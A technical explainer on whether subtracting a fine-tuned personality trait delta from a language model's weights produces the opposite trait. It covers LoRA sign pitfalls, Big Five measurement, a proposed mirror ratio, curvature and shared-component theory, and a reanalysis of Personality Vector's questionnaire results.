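# Subtracting a trait from a language model's weights: does it produce the opposite trait?

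## What it means to subtract a trait, and what would count as its opposite

Subtracting a trait is a way to change a large language model's behavior by doing arithmetic on its weights, the numbers inside the model. A developer trains a copy of the model to show a trait, such as extraversion or a habit of flattery, and measures how much each weight changed. The developer then changes the original model's weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction. If the training made the copy outgoing, the subtraction might make the original reserved, as one might expect, or it might make it merely less outgoing, flat, or broken. Telling these results apart requires definitions, because the opposite of a personality trait is less obvious than the opposite of a number.

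### Weights, fine-tuning and the trait delta

A language model predicts what text comes next, and its weights are the numbers it uses to do so. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that researchers often use for this work, has about eight billion of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of a model on 10,000 dialogues each, with one copy for the high version and one for the low version of each of five personality traits. Each copy has the same architecture as the original but slightly different weights.

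Write $\theta_{\text{start}}$ for the weights of the starting model and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for the weights after fine-tuning. The trait delta is the difference between them:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

It is a list as long as the model itself, with one entry per weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called it a task vector and used its negative mainly to make models forget things. Sun and colleagues call theirs a personality vector. To apply a delta, one multiplies it by a number, the scale $\alpha$, and adds the result to the starting model:

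$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\tau$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this gives the fine-tuned model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it gives the starting model. At $\alpha = -1$ every weight moves as far as training moved it, but in the opposite direction. For example, a weight that training raised from 0.50 to 0.53 drops to 0.47. This is plain negation, which adds a negated delta to the model. Other scales also work. Sun and colleagues went up to 2 and found that the trait kept growing past the strength that training had given it.

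Ilharco and colleagues describe negation as extrapolation, a step from the fine-tuned model back through the starting model and beyond it. The model's behaviour was evaluated during training on the way to $\alpha = 1$ but never at $\alpha = -1$, and the data behind an extraversion delta need not contain any introverted speech. In trait experiments, the starting model has usually gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, so it has a personality of sorts before anyone adds or subtracts anything.

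### LoRA adapters and a trap with signs

Storing eight billion differences for every trait is wasteful, and many experiments train a LoRA adapter instead (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). The starting weights stay frozen. They sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that multiply the signal $x$ passing through a layer, and for each grid the adapter holds two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. The layer's output $h$ becomes

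$$h + BAx$$

For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 64, $A$ and $B$ together hold about half a million numbers in place of nearly 17 million. Their product $BA$ has the full size of the grid, and it is the trait delta for that grid. (Software usually multiplies the product by a constant as well. In the documentation of Hugging Face, whose PEFT library many developers use to train adapters, the constant is "lora_alpha" divided by the rank. It belongs to the delta and has nothing to do with the scale $\alpha$.)

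To negate an adapter whose weight change is the product $BA$, one flips the sign of only one matrix. Flipping both changes nothing, since $(-B)(-A) = BA$. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points this out and flips $B$ alone. Other negative scales cause the same problem. For example, multiplying both matrices by −0.5 gives $+0.25\,BA$, which adds a quarter of the original weight change instead of subtracting half of it. Someone who flipped both signs would get the trained extravert back unchanged and might conclude that subtraction does not work.

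*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that an adapter affects the model only through the product $BA$. For any invertible matrix $g$ of the right size, $Bg^{-1}$ and $gA$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$. The double sign flip is the case where $g$ is minus the identity matrix. Arithmetic on the separate factors can therefore give different answers for two adapters that behave identically, a problem that arithmetic on the products avoids.

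This error can occur with ordinary software. In the library documented by AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the default merging method multiplies both $A$ and $B$ by the same weight, so a negative sign cancels out in their product. A second method applies the negative sign only to $B$, which corrects the sign of the product, but with normalisation switched off, a weight of −0.5 still scales the product by −0.25. A third method combines the products themselves. According to the PEFT release notes, Hugging Face's library merged adapters only with positive weights until version 0.18.0. Readers of any experiment with negated adapters may want to check which matrix the experimenters negated, or whether they multiplied the product directly.

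### Measuring personality in a language model

Much of this research takes its traits from the Big Five, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes as the dominant dimensional framework in personality psychology. The five traits, each a continuous scale, are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence and self-control), extraversion (boldness and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and distress).

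One way to place a model on these scales is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, including one about whether the respondent is sometimes shy or inhibited. Language models often rate themselves unreliably, so Sun and colleagues turned the items into interview questions, let the model reply in ordinary sentences, and had a GPT model score each reply from 1 to 5. Other questionnaires are multiple-choice.

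Subtracting a delta could shift a model's personality scores even if it changed only how readily the model agrees, because the 44-item questionnaire has 28 items where agreement counts toward a trait and only 16 where it counts against one. *Personality in weight space*, a study of 134 trait adapters for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, gave the model the questionnaire before applying any adapter. The model's average agreement was 4.64 out of 5 on the first kind of item and still 2.88 on the second, which the paper interprets as a strong bias toward saying yes.

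The other common measure is a judge, a second language model that rates how strongly a trait comes through in the first model's replies to everyday requests. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) used a judge with a scale from −4 to +4, which they calibrated against a human-validated panel, alongside a multiple-choice questionnaire. They treat the questionnaire as a measure of how the model identifies itself, and note that it can fail because a verbose model may not answer with a single letter and a neurotic one might deny being neurotic. The judge's ratings deserve more weight in deciding whether subtraction produces an opposite trait, because they concern the text a user would receive.

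Both measures have a highest and a lowest possible score. Baines and colleagues' starting model scored about +2 on openness, so its score could rise by only about 2 points but fall by about 6. That alone can make equally large changes to the weights look three times as strong in one direction as in the other.

### Four possible results

Suppose a model suggests a party when asked to plan a free Saturday, and a developer then subtracts an extraversion delta from its weights. The new model might suggest a long walk alone and an evening with a book, and treat the lack of company as the best part. That reply would show the mirror trait, since one would expect it from a model trained on introverted dialogue. Suggesting dinner with two friends would show a weaker version of the old trait, with a lower extraversion score but no introversion.

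A reply can also lack personality altogether. After subtracting personality deltas, Sun and colleagues found disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings" among the answers. That sentence isn't introverted, but a scorer who must rate its sociability will probably give it a low score, so in a table of averages the absence of a trait is hard to tell from its reversal.

Subtraction can also damage the model. If it disturbs too much of what the model has learned, the model repeats itself, drifts off topic or stops writing sentences. A broken model can still score very well on a test for the absence of a trait, so trait scores mean little without a check that the model can still predict ordinary text. Ilharco and colleagues give an extreme example, though from a method other than subtraction. They ran training backwards on toxic comments, which made GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model,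 steadily worse at predicting them. The share of its outputs that counted as toxic fell to 0.0%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

### The opposite depends on the trait

Extraversion has two poles. Introverts have tastes and habits of their own, and a writer could produce thousands of recognizable examples of introverted speech. *PERSONA* (2026), a method that steers a model's internal activity while the model runs, uses two separate vectors for each Big Five dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. To reduce extraversion, it applies the "solitary" vector instead of subtracting the "outgoing" one.

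Some Big Five traits have clearer opposites than others. Low neuroticism means calm, and a reply with no emotion also looks calm, so the opposite of neuroticism is nearly the same as its absence. Agreeableness combines several traits. When Baines and colleagues lowered it, the model complied with harmful requests more often, although one might expect a disagreeable model to refuse more. Their definition covered trust and compliance but also altruism and concern for others, and losing altruism and concern may have had more effect than losing trust and compliance.

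Toxicity is a one-pole trait, because its opposite is ordinary speech rather than something actively contrary to abuse. Ilharco and colleagues made their toxic model from online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, and their contrasting model from comments scoring below 0.2, which are unremarkable rather than especially kind. The toxicity measure also ends at ordinary speech. It cannot go below zero, and their starting model already averaged 0.06. Removing a one-pole trait is therefore the same as reaching its opposite, so successful removal provides little evidence about whether subtraction can create a new disposition.

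Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is different again because the desirable state lies between it and contrarianism, in which the model disputes whatever the user says. A model that stops flattering should agree with users who are right and correct users who are wrong. Tests often cover only part of this range. Baines and colleagues counted how often a model apologised after a user wrongly told it it had made a mistake. A balanced model would score near zero, but so would a stubborn one that never admits a mistake. Separating them would require cases in which the user's complaint is correct.

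### A fair comparison, and a number for it

The best standard for a mirror trait is opposite-pole training, which means fine-tuning the starting model directly on examples of the opposite trait. The comparison is fair only if subtraction and opposite-pole training both start from the same model, since a model that is already reserved has less room to become more so. The training recipe should also match, including the kind and number of examples, because the recipe itself can change behaviour. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with their usual pipeline and a written character description that ruled out any shift on the Big Five. The adapter still raised or lowered various behaviours, and it affected mistaken apologies almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did. Negating a delta reverses any component that comes from the recipe along with the trait, whereas opposite-pole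 training adds that component in its usual direction.

The two changes should also be of similar size, which is usually measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of a delta's squared entries. Plain negation leaves the norm unchanged, so if opposite-pole training moved the weights twice as far, it would have an advantage unrelated to direction. Baines and colleagues come close to matching sizes. For each Big Five trait, they trained an amplifier, an adapter that raises the trait, and a suppressor, which lowers it, and all these adapters have roughly equal norms. Other groups adjust the scale of the delta after training. Zhang and colleagues tuned it on validation data, and their best negative scale was −1 for LoRA adapters but −0.5 for full fine-tuning, so not all their results describe plain negation.

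With $s$ for the trait score and $\theta_{\text{opp}}$ for the model after opposite-pole training, the mirror ratio is

$$m = \frac{s(\theta_{\text{start}} - \tau) - s(\theta_{\text{start}})}{s(\theta_{\text{opp}}) - s(\theta_{\text{start}})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that subtraction moved the score as far as direct training did. A ratio of 0 means that subtraction had no effect, and a negative ratio means that it moved the score in the opposite direction from direct training.

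In an invented example, a judge scores extraversion from −4 to +4, and the starting model scores +1. Training for extraversion brings it to +3, and training for introversion brings it to −3, a change of −4. Subtracting the extraversion delta from the starting model brings it to −1, a change of −2. The mirror ratio is −2 divided by −4, or 0.5. Someone who compared only adding and subtracting the extraversion delta would see changes of +2 and −2 and might report a perfect reversal, even though direct training for introversion moves the model twice as far.

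The ratio is only as reliable as the scores used to calculate it. A model that produces a string of disclaimers, or one that is damaged, can get a fairly high ratio if the judge rates its replies as introverted, so the ratio has to be reported with the replies themselves and some test of coherence. The ratio is also unstable when opposite-pole training can change the score only slightly. If the starting toxicity is 0.06, no method can lower the average by more than 0.06, so an error of 0.01 in the negated model's score shifts the ratio by at least a sixth.

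## Theory: why the negative of a delta need not be the delta of the opposite trait

Suppose a developer uses the same recipe to train one copy of a model on extraverted dialogue and another on introverted dialogue. If the two trait deltas were exact negatives, subtracting the extravert delta from the original model would produce the introverted model. Training does not ensure that they are exact negatives. Both copies learn to write dialogue, so their deltas can share changes unrelated to personality. A network's behaviour is also not a linear function of its weights, and trait scales have minimum and maximum scores.

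### What the two poles have in common

Any two deltas can be split into a common part $c$ and a part $t$ on which they differ:

$$\tau_{\text{high}} = c + t, \qquad \tau_{\text{low}} = c - t$$

Here $c$ is the average of the two deltas and $t$ is half their difference. The split is plain algebra and works for any two lists of numbers. The assumption lies in how one reads it, namely that $c$ holds what the recipe teaches at either pole, such as speaking in the first person or in a chatty register, and that $t$ holds the trait. Negating the extravert's delta then gives

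$$-\tau_{\text{high}} = -c - t = \tau_{\text{low}} - 2c$$

The trait part matches the introvert's delta, but the shared component has the wrong sign, so the two resulting models end up $2c$ apart.

A model with two weights can show the effect. Let the first weight carry the shared component and the second the trait, with $\tau_{\text{high}} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\tau_{\text{low}} = (0.8, -0.6)$. Both deltas have a norm of 1, so their cosine is $0.64 - 0.36 = +0.28$, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. Training toward opposite poles therefore moved the weights in somewhat similar directions.

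Negation gives $(-0.8, -0.6)$, which changes the trait weight by −0.6, the same amount as training for introversion does. If the trait score depends on that weight alone, the mirror ratio is 1. Comparing the full weights could still suggest that subtraction leads away from introversion, because the negated delta has a cosine of −0.28 with $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and the negated model lies 1.6 from the introvert model, while the starting model lies only 1 from it.

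Half the difference between the two deltas is

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}}{2} = (0, 0.6)$$

This is a contrastive delta. The shared component has cancelled, so a developer can add or subtract the delta without changing the first weight. Scaled up to a norm of 1, it would move the trait by 1 instead of 0.6. But building it requires a trained model for each pole, so someone still has to collect introverted dialogue.

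The same reasoning holds for billions of weights. When the two deltas have equal norms, $c$ and $t$ are perpendicular, and the trait part makes up a fraction $(1 - \text{cosine})/2$ of each delta's squared norm, which is 0.36 in the example. Subtraction and opposite-pole training give the same model only when the cosine is −1, which makes the shared component zero.

The shared component can also change the trait score itself. Suppose training for either trait makes the model chattier, which alone raises judged extraversion by 0.2 points, while the trait part moves the score by 0.6 in the intended direction. Training for extraversion then raises the score by 0.8, training for introversion lowers it by 0.4, and subtracting the extraversion delta lowers it by 0.8. Subtraction looks twice as effective as direct training for introversion (a mirror ratio of 2), but 0.2 points of its effect come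 from removing chattiness. If the shared component instead lowers judged extraversion by 0.2, subtraction lowers the score by 0.4 and direct training lowers it by 0.8, for a ratio of 0.5.

Sun and colleagues attribute the disclaimers in their negated models to the removal of a broad region of weight space where all their personality deltas overlap. They measured the overlap and inferred that it contains common conversational structure and emotional expression. Removing it would weaken the model's general ability to hold a conversation.

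In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that a toxicity delta shared with other deltas, then negated the rest. To find the shared directions, they computed each delta's column space (the output directions it can affect) for each weight matrix and projected onto these spaces one after another. They counted directions that stayed nearly unchanged through all the projections as shared. This method cut toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark by 47% without lowering performance on general-knowledge tests, whereas negating whole toxic deltas lowered performance on knowledge and reasoning.

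This supports the idea that ordinary deltas contain useful material that negation destroys. But the shared part the method finds is not quite $c$. The method ignores signs, because a matrix and its negative have the same column space. Given an extraversion delta and an introversion delta, it could therefore classify the trait itself as shared. It is better suited to a collection of deltas for different behaviours than to the two poles of one trait.

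### Curvature

Even a delta without any shared component can fail to reverse cleanly. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, start from the usual first-order approximation of a network $f$ with input $x$:

$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\tau) \approx f(x;\, \theta_{\text{start}}) + \alpha\, \tau^{\top} \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_{\text{start}})$$

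The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. If the linear approximation were exact, changing $\alpha$ from 1 to −1 would reverse the change in every output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the approximation on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. After fine-tuning on eight image tasks, they replaced each network with its linear approximation, and accuracy dropped significantly for every model size. Fine-tuning had therefore relied on effects that the approximation leaves out.

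Some of these effects arise simply because a delta changes several layers at once. Take two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and ignore the nonlinear step that normally sits between them:

$$(W_2 + \alpha\Delta_2)(W_1 + \alpha\Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + \alpha(\Delta_2W_1 + W_2\Delta_1) + \alpha^2\Delta_2\Delta_1$$

When the scale $\alpha$ changes sign, so does the term in $\alpha$, but the term in $\alpha^2$ stays the same. For example, if both weights are 1 and the delta changes each by 0.5, adding the delta raises their product by 1.25, to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while subtracting it lowers the product by only 0.75, to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

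A trait score $s(\alpha)$ has the same structure. To second order,

$$s(\alpha) \approx s(0) + a\alpha + b\alpha^2$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$, and measurements at $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ are enough to separate the two effects:

$$\text{odd part} = \frac{s(\alpha) - s(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{even part} = \frac{s(\alpha) + s(-\alpha)}{2} - s(0)$$

Reversing the sign of the scale reverses only the odd part. In the example with two weights, the odd part is 1 and the even part is 0.25. Halving the scale halves the odd part but cuts the second-order even part to a quarter, so a mismatch caused by curvature should shrink quickly at small scales. A mismatch caused by the shared component will not shrink quickly, because that component also has an effect in a perfectly linear model.

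For fluency and general ability, the even part is usually a loss in both directions. Long training has brought the starting model close to a peak in these abilities, and near a peak the curve bends downward whichever way the weights move. Suppose a model's coherence score is 90 before any change, 86 after adding a delta and 74 after subtracting it. The even part is −10 and the odd part is 6, so moving the weights lowers the score by 10 points on average, with subtraction 6 points worse than that average and addition 6 points better. Addition should do less damage because the training that produced the delta penalises incoherent replies on the way to $\alpha = 1$ but never at $\alpha = -1$.

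In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured curves of this kind in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They changed a single layer using ordinary weight updates, LoRA adapters, or vectors added to the model's activations, and varied the scale of the change from negative to positive. They paired each prompt with two answers of opposite polarity, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They defined the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and used the combined probability of both answers to measure utility, the model's ability to produce a valid reply.

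For all three kinds of change, preference was mostly an odd function of the scale and utility mostly an even one. Preference changed almost linearly near zero and levelled off further out, while utility was highest around zero and declined in both directions.

Their explanation is that normal inputs keep a model's internal activity within a limited region, and later layers can only interpret activity near that region. A large push in either direction leaves it. They fitted the preference log-odds with

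$$(a\alpha + \beta)\,D(\alpha) + b$$

where $a$, $\beta$ and $b$ are constants and $D$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the activity moves out of the region. The fit was close in most settings, with an $R^2$ above 0.95. Because earlier work had found that models often respond unequally in opposite directions, they gave $D$ separate parameters for positive and negative scales, which means that its decay at +1 need not match its decay at −1. As $D$ approaches zero, the straight-line gain disappears too. A developer who finds too little introversion at a scale of −1 and tries −3 might therefore get worse text without getting more introversion.

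These experiments changed only one layer, so their results include none of the products between changed layers shown above. The effect of a delta spread over the whole network may curve more. The preference measure is also limited, because it compares only two answers that the experimenters supplied. A model can rank the introverted answer above the extraverted one and still write neither when it generates text freely.

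The damage from a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. As a control, Ilharco and colleagues added random changes to the weights of a small CLIP model, matching the magnitude of a real delta in each layer. Average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell only from 48.3% to 45.7%, while subtracting the real deltas lowered it to 24.0%. Directions that come from training affect behaviour far more than random ones, which makes it harder to predict from a delta's norm alone how a model will respond to subtracting it.

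### Headroom and saturation

A starting model that scores near one end of a scale has little room to move further that way, so adding and subtracting a delta can change the score by extremely unequal amounts. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), one starting model scored 3.60 out of 100 for sycophancy. Adding an ordinary trait delta raised this to 89.55, a gain of about 86 points. Subtracting it could lower the score by at most 3.60, even if it made the model consistently contrarian. For another trait, the starting score was 0.00, so the score could not fall.

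Scores often become compressed well before they reach the end of their scale. Suppose a model chooses the extraverted answer to a question with probability 0.95. Its log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, are 2.94. If adding a delta raises the log-odds by 2, the probability becomes 0.993, and if subtracting it lowers them by 2, the probability becomes 0.72. Measured in probability, subtraction appears to have about five times the effect of addition, although both changed the log-odds by the same amount. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which is one advantage of the measure Xu and colleagues chose. Ratings from a judge are harder to convert to log-odds.

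The mirror ratio removes much of this distortion, because subtraction and opposite-pole training move the score toward the same end of the scale. The ratio is uninformative when both resulting models reach that end. For example, a balanced model and a contrarian one can both score 0 for sycophancy.

### What theorems about negation establish

Most formal results about negated deltas concern forgetting. They show that the edited model does worse on the task that produced the delta, or that it keeps its performance on other tasks. Neither result implies that the model acquires the opposite trait. An introverted model would be worse than an extraverted one at predicting extraverted dialogue, but so would a model that answers everything with a disclaimer or writes gibberish.

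Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove a result of this type. Let $d(x)$ be the amount by which fine-tuning changes the output for input $x$. Under their assumptions the network behaves almost linearly, so the fine-tuned model outputs $f(x) + d(x)$ and the negated model $f(x) - d(x)$. If fine-tuning has learned the task, the correct answer is $f(x) + d(x)$ plus some noise, and the negated model misses it by $2d(x)$. The gap in expected squared error is therefore about

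$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(x)^2\big]$$

which is positive whenever fine-tuning changed anything. (The definition printed beside the theorem subtracts the delta from the fine-tuned model, which would merely restore the starting model. The proof subtracts it from the starting model.) By the same argument, the starting model misses by $d(x)$, so negation roughly quadruples the starting model's excess error.

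The assumptions are strong. The transformer must be extremely wide and must predict a number, and gradient descent must stop at a theoretically optimal point that nobody can compute in practice. The starting model must also differ from the target in a way that the linearised network can represent. In personality training, by contrast, the network has a fixed width and predicts words.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem compares the negated model only with the fine-tuned one. Subtraction would reflect each of the fine-tuned model's outputs through the starting model's output. If the starting model answers 3 and the fine-tuned model answers 5, the negated model would answer 1. Training on the opposite trait would give the same result only if its examples were these reflected outputs. Numbers can be reflected this way, but no comparable rule turns an extraverted paragraph into an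 introverted one.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues rely on a weaker property than linearity. They call a model weight-disentangled if each delta changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. This definition requires tasks whose inputs do not overlap, such as satellite images and pictures of cars. Extraversion and introversion don't meet this requirement, because both are ways of answering the same prompts. Weight disentanglement also doesn't determine how a delta changes the outputs on its own task, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that a disentangled model can still perform poorly at some scales.

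Their experiments suggest that curvature makes subtraction less effective. For the largest CLIP model, negation reduced average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.4% to 18.0%, with the scale chosen to retain 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task. When they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself and negated that delta, accuracy fell to 7.9%. A network of the same size with random weights scored 5.2%, so the linear model had lost nearly all its ability on the target tasks, but it had not learned an opposite, and an image task with dozens of categories has no obvious one.

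*Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves a limit on how much negating one delta can change the loss on unrelated tasks. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that in logistic regression, a simple classifier, subtracting a delta converges, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss, does not. This helps explain why subtraction tends to do less damage, because the loss has no upper limit, whereas ordinary training has already fixed the length of the delta.

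*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of opposites because it includes contradictory tasks. It analyses a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to decide whether a pattern $\mu$ or its opposite $-\mu$ is more common in the input, and two tasks are contradictory if their patterns are negatively correlated. The edited model receives the full delta for task 1 plus $\lambda$ times the delta for task 2. If the tasks are unrelated, any $\lambda$ of zero or below leaves the model with a substantial error on task 2. If they are contradictory, the same holds for negative $\lambda$ within a certain range. The bound on task 1's error grows with the size of $\lambda$, so the theorem does not justify ever larger subtractions.

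Li and colleagues illustrated this with coloured digits that an image model had to classify as odd or even. With unrelated tasks, accuracy on task 2 fell to 50.34%, which is chance. With contradictory tasks it fell to 4.97%, so the model gave the wrong answer about 95% of the time. That is a real reversal, but subtraction probably contributed little to it. The model also contained the full delta for task 1, which in effect is opposite-pole training. In the main experiment, 95% of odd digits were red in task 1 and 5% in task 2, with the proportions swapped for even digits. A model that followed task 1's colour rule would score about 5% on task 2 without any subtraction. Li and colleagues observed good unlearning of contradictory tasks from $\lambda = 0$, where nothing is subtracted, downward.

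Another of their theorems does deal with acquiring a new task. It combines deltas from mutually unrelated tasks, with scale $\lambda_i$ for task $i$ and correlation $\gamma_i$ between that task's pattern and the new one's. Success follows if no scale is too large and if, for some constant $c_0$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\gamma_i \geq 1 + c_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \lambda_i\gamma_i^2 \geq 1 + c_0$$

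Getting the exact opposite of one task by subtraction means setting $\gamma = -1$ and choosing a negative $\lambda$. With $\lambda = -1.5$, the sum on the left is +1.5, as required, but the sum on the right is −1.5. A negative $\lambda$ can never satisfy the condition on the right, because there it multiplies a square, which is never negative. The theorem therefore never guarantees a new task from subtraction alone. This does not prove that subtraction must fail, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

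The squared term probably reflects attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input a transformer uses. A task and its exact opposite depend on the same tokens and differ only in the answer. Negating the delta reverses the answer, but it also turns attention away from the tokens the model needs to give the opposite answer. Even in this very small transformer, the deltas for a task and its opposite seem to share a component, the ability to find the relevant tokens, and negation removes it.

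Subtracting one delta was more useful when another was added. Li and colleagues searched for the best scales to apply to the deltas of two existing tasks, one similar to a new digit task and one that contradicted it. They found +1.2 for the similar task and −0.6 for the contradictory one. This combination reached 91.74% accuracy on the new task, compared with 88.10% for the similar task's delta alone and 92.21% for direct fine-tuning.

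## Questionnaire evidence: ten Big Five deltas subtracted

One of the four experiments in *Personality Vector* directly tests whether subtracting a personality delta produces the opposite trait. Sun and colleagues trained a model for each pole of each Big Five trait, so their published scores can be used to compare subtraction with training on the opposite pole. Subtraction lowered the trait score in all ten cases, including the five low-pole deltas, where producing the opposite trait would have raised it.

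### Training data and interviews

The training dialogues came from a dataset that Li, Liu and colleagues built from 10,000 short social scenarios (*BIG5-CHAT*, 2024). In each scenario, one person makes a remark and another replies. The researchers generated ten replies to every remark, one for the high and one for the low level of each trait. To make the style realistic, they steered the text generator with models trained on Facebook posts whose writers had known Big Five scores. All ten sets of replies therefore share the same situations and one-reply format, and all are written as one person talking to another.

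Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set for three epochs. Training on extraverted replies, for example, gave a high delta, and training on introverted ones gave a low delta. They subtracted all ten deltas at a scale of −1. The comparison with opposite-pole training is fairly clean because the starting model, recipe and number of examples match. However, they do not report the norms of the deltas, so some may be larger than others.

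In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) developed the interview method for role-playing models, which puts each question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Each trait score on the 44-item Big Five Inventory depends on only eight to ten questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) lists ten items for openness, nine each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each for extraversion and neuroticism.

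OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the answers on a scale where 1 meant not showing the trait at all, 3 meant neutral and 5 meant showing it strongly. As a check, ten people scored 400 of the same answers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another and 0.92 with GPT-4o's.

### Subtracting the high deltas

| Trait | Starting model | Trained high | Trained low | High delta subtracted | Low delta subtracted |
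|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the high-openness delta lowered openness by 1.96 points, nearly as much as training on low-openness dialogue, which lowered it by 2.18. The mirror ratio, the first change divided by the second, is 0.90 for openness, 0.55 for conscientiousness, 0.56 for agreeableness, 1.71 for extraversion and 3.43 for neuroticism.

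The neuroticism ratio of 3.43 is high mostly because direct training did so little, so it is weak evidence that subtraction works far better. Calm dialogue lowered neuroticism by only 0.37 points, and introverted dialogue lowered extraversion by only 0.85. If the score of 2.20 for the model trained on calm dialogue were off by 0.1 in either direction, the neuroticism ratio could be as low as 2.7 or as high as 4.7.

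*BIG5-CHAT* suggests that a different training method would have lowered the comparison model's scores further, making them harder for subtraction to match. Li and colleagues started with the similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 3.0 on both extraversion and neuroticism in an ordinary questionnaire. Ordinary fine-tuning on low-trait dialogue lowered extraversion only to 2.7 and neuroticism to 2.5. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer calm replies over anxious ones to the same remarks, which lowered neuroticism to 1.1. If the comparison model in *Personality Vector* had reached 1.1, the mirror ratio would have been 0.86 instead of 3.43. Sun and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning because they understood *BIG5-CHAT* to have found it better than DPO, although that paper reports no substantial difference between the two.

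The ratios also don't show where the scores ended up. Subtracting the high-agreeableness delta left the model at 2.60, slightly below the neutral score of 3, while direct training for low agreeableness brought it to 1.33. The directly trained model produced lines such as "I'm only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal." A model that scores 2.60 could be mildly disagreeable, or neither agreeable nor disagreeable. Conscientiousness, at 2.76, is even closer to neutral. Extraversion and neuroticism fell to 1.35 and 1.30, near the bottom of the scale, so they look more like reversals if the scores reflect personality.

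### Subtracting the low deltas

Subtracting the low-openness delta lowered the model's openness from 4.24 to 3.44. It would have raised openness if a negated delta produced the opposite trait. Agreeableness fell by 0.64 points, conscientiousness by 0.43 and neuroticism by 0.82. Extraversion fell by 0.05, too little to distinguish from no change. The mirror ratios are all negative: −1.05 for openness, −1.42 for agreeableness, −0.35 for conscientiousness, −0.45 for neuroticism and −0.03 for extraversion.

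Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score, and they take this as confirmation that the deltas contain directional information about the trait. But in their table, all ten scores are below the starting model's, so swapped row labels would not resolve the conflict. The table does show higher scores after subtracting a low delta than after subtracting the high delta for the same trait. In four of the five traits, subtracting the low delta also gave higher scores than training directly for the low pole.

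The possible error is also in the version that Sun and colleagues published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, which has the same sentence and table. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the conference paper, listed no erratum for it in February 2026. The preprint, posted in September 2025, was still in its first version that December.

Limited room at the top of the scale cannot explain these results. Openness and agreeableness started at 4.24 out of 5, so the ceiling would have limited any rise to 0.76, but it could not have made them fall. Neuroticism had 2.43 points of room above it and still fell. It is also the strangest case in the table, because two exactly opposite changes to the weights both lowered it. Training on calm dialogue lowered it to 2.20, and subtracting that training's delta lowered it to 1.75.

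The odd and even parts of the score show the difference between high and low deltas. For the high-openness delta, adding gives 5.00 and subtracting gives 2.28:

$$\text{odd} = \frac{5.00 - 2.28}{2} = 1.36, \qquad \text{even} = \frac{5.00 + 2.28}{2} - 4.24 = -0.60$$

For the low-openness delta, adding gives 2.06 and subtracting gives 3.44:

$$\text{odd} = \frac{2.06 - 3.44}{2} = -0.69, \qquad \text{even} = \frac{2.06 + 3.44}{2} - 4.24 = -1.49$$

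Adding and subtracting the high delta mostly move openness in opposite directions, while adding or subtracting the low delta mostly lowers it. For all five traits, the part of the change that reverses with the delta's sign (the odd part) is larger than the part that doesn't (the even part) for the high delta, and smaller for the low delta.

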